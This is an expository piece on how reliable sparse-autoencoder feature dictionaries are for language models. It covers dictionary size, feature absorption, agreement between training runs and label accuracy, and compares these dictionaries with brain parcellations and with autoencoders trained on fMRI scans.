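A lobe of the brain, such as the frontal lobe, is a large piece of cortex containing many areas with different functions. Li and colleagues' lobes are also few, large and varied, and the features in a lobe tend to be closer to one another than to features outside it. But "close" here means that two features have similar directions, not that they use neighbouring units. Every direction can use all 2,304 coordinates of the model's residual stream, so a feature for code and a feature for dialogue share the same units, and no lobe has a separate set of units that could be removed.

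The lobes have more in common with the brain networks that neuroscientists find by grouping regions whose activity rises and falls together. Even that comparison is loose, because a block of 256 tokens usually has one subject, so the features in a lobe may be better described by the kind of document they appear in than by any function. Li and colleagues did not silence a lobe to see what the model could no longer do, and they describe their comparison with the brain as playful and imprecise.

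### What happens when the dictionary grows

The features that make up a lobe depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. They found that larger dictionaries also differ from smaller ones in ways other than making finer divisions, so we can't assume that every size gives a correct map at its own scale.

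One difference is that small dictionaries omit some information. The researchers compared two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. They measured the similarity of two features' directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine of at least 0.7, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked.

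Large dictionaries also contain features for combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may have nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a blue square takes a value of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, needs a value of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if colour and shape are unrelated.

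Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four components. The components of the "Albert Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not capture everything in a feature like "Einstein".

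A third problem, called absorption, is that a broad feature can stay inactive on inputs that fit its label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. The direction for "lion" can include the information that the word starts with L, so the dictionary can represent the word with one fewer active feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in dictionaries that were larger or allowed fewer active features. Absorption is easy to overlook because every text that activates the broad feature still fits the label "starts with L", and the label is wrong only about the L words that don't activate it.

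### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a small model, Pythia-160M, the autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

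Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature, although shared features had better labels on average. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on activity were more stable than those that kept the k largest numbers. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had reported over 90% agreement.

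Rival brain atlases disagree at least as much as feature dictionaries do, but they used different brains and different measurements. Glasser and colleagues' two group maps are a fairer comparison because they came from the same method, and they agreed on 96% of the cortex. Overlap in area and the number of matched features are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a modern parcellation is far more repeatable than a large dictionary.

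Atlases can also agree on a large region while dividing it differently, as they do with Brodmann's area 19, and dictionaries may behave similarly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that changed from run to run lay within small sets of directions that recurred. If that is generally true, naming a coarse group, such as the lobe for code and mathematics, may be safer than naming any one of its members.

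Ghosh and colleagues also found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens did this almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Brain maps are held to a similar practical standard.

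### Evidence for a stable core

The best evidence that features are more than a convenience comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its content. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

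Peng and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a model's activity consists of sparse combinations of fixed features, a well-trained dictionary with m entries will recover every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant C times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the features beyond the m-th have a combined frequency of about 1/m on the same scale, so the theorem guarantees recovery up to i = √(m/C). Making the dictionary four times as large doubles the number of guaranteed features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

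The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return in still larger dictionaries. For words starting with "a", the best feature got worse and then better as the dictionary grew. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed as many active features in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest, which suggests that some splitting comes from limiting each text to too few features.

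Larger dictionaries can also separate meanings that a smaller one mixes in a single feature. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers films. The dictionary with 131,072 features had separate features for the two.

Peng's results are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found. Only about 2,900 directions persisted, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. There seems to be a stable core of common features and a long tail of rarer ones that depend on the training run.

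### Evidence against trusting the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so that they could compare the features each one learned with the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those were very common. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

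The test was harder than real conditions in one respect, because it had about one active feature for every five dimensions, while Li's dictionary has one for every 56. But the task was not impossible, since one type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary dictionaries with versions whose learning they had restricted. In the most successful restricted version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

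| Test | Ordinary training | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers reasonably conclude that these tests cannot certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features, but the restricted dictionaries were far from random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With a frozen random encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Learning clearly matters, but this comparison makes a label accuracy of 0.87 much less impressive.

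Average scores also hide differences between features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked their features by dominance, a feature's average share of its dictionary's total activity. They gave a language model a feature's label and three texts and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The most dominant features therefore had slightly worse labels, though two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show this gap.

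Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one dictionary, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, yet their directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either to the model's activity made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount in the same set of prompts. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. Names based on what activates these features would correctly distinguish them, but would not show that they affect the model's output in nearly the same way.

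### Finding features in brain scans

While Mao and colleagues matched the features of vision models to voxels, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, trained sparse autoencoders on the brain scans themselves. The scans came from eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, and the team worked on each of a set of known visual regions separately. Here x held the signals of a region's voxels instead of a model's units, so each feature was a pattern across voxels. To get more data, they also used a program to predict people's responses to 120,000 photographs that nobody in the study had seen, and added these predictions to the scans.

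To name a pattern, the researchers took the 0.2% of photographs that activated it most and calculated what share of them fitted each of about 1,300 concepts. A concept counted as found if its score exceeded 0.5 for at least one pattern. They compared the sparse autoencoder with single voxels and with independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for finding voxels that vary together. The table gives the average number of concepts found per person.

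| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |
| Sparse autoencoder and ICA | 105 | 250 |

With measured responses alone, the sparse autoencoder found about two and a half times as many concepts as single voxels did. Part of its advantage over ICA may come from having more patterns, since each pattern is another chance to match a concept. With the predictions added, the two methods found almost the same number of concepts, but that result also depends on the prediction program's assumptions.

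Many of the patterns have much more specific names than the regions they were found in. In the body area, the researchers found patterns for surfing, soccer and brushing teeth. In the place area, they found separate patterns for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. When they scored the average activity of whole regions instead, they got the familiar names, such as people and faces for the face area. They call the regions polysemantic, and the patterns describe some of the content that a region's name leaves out.

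But the standard for a name was lenient. With half of the photographs set aside for the final evaluation, the top 0.2% of a person's measured responses is only about ten photographs. A correction for rare concepts can double a score, so a rare concept can pass even if it appears in only a quarter of the top photographs. The final score also averages measured and predicted responses, so a score of 0.8 on the predicted responses can offset 0.3 on the measured ones. Like the labels for artificial neurons, these names are based only on the strongest responses.

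The concepts recurred across people, but often they were not specific to the region. For the face area, pairs of people had an average overlap of 73% in their concepts, which was not significantly higher than after the researchers randomly shuffled the regions. Many of the shared concepts therefore probably also occur in other visual regions. The overlap across all eight people, 42%, was significantly higher than after this shuffling.

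For now, the patterns describe the preferences of part of a region better than the region's name does, but they are less reliable as names. The name "face area" is based on controlled comparisons, and researchers can find the area in a new person with a short test, whereas a pattern's name is based on photographs in which many things occur together. A pattern's name also describes voxels, so it cannot show whether any single neuron prefers surfing. Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the new patterns will take targeted experiments. For the surfing pattern, that would mean showing people surfers, empty waves and other athletes separately.
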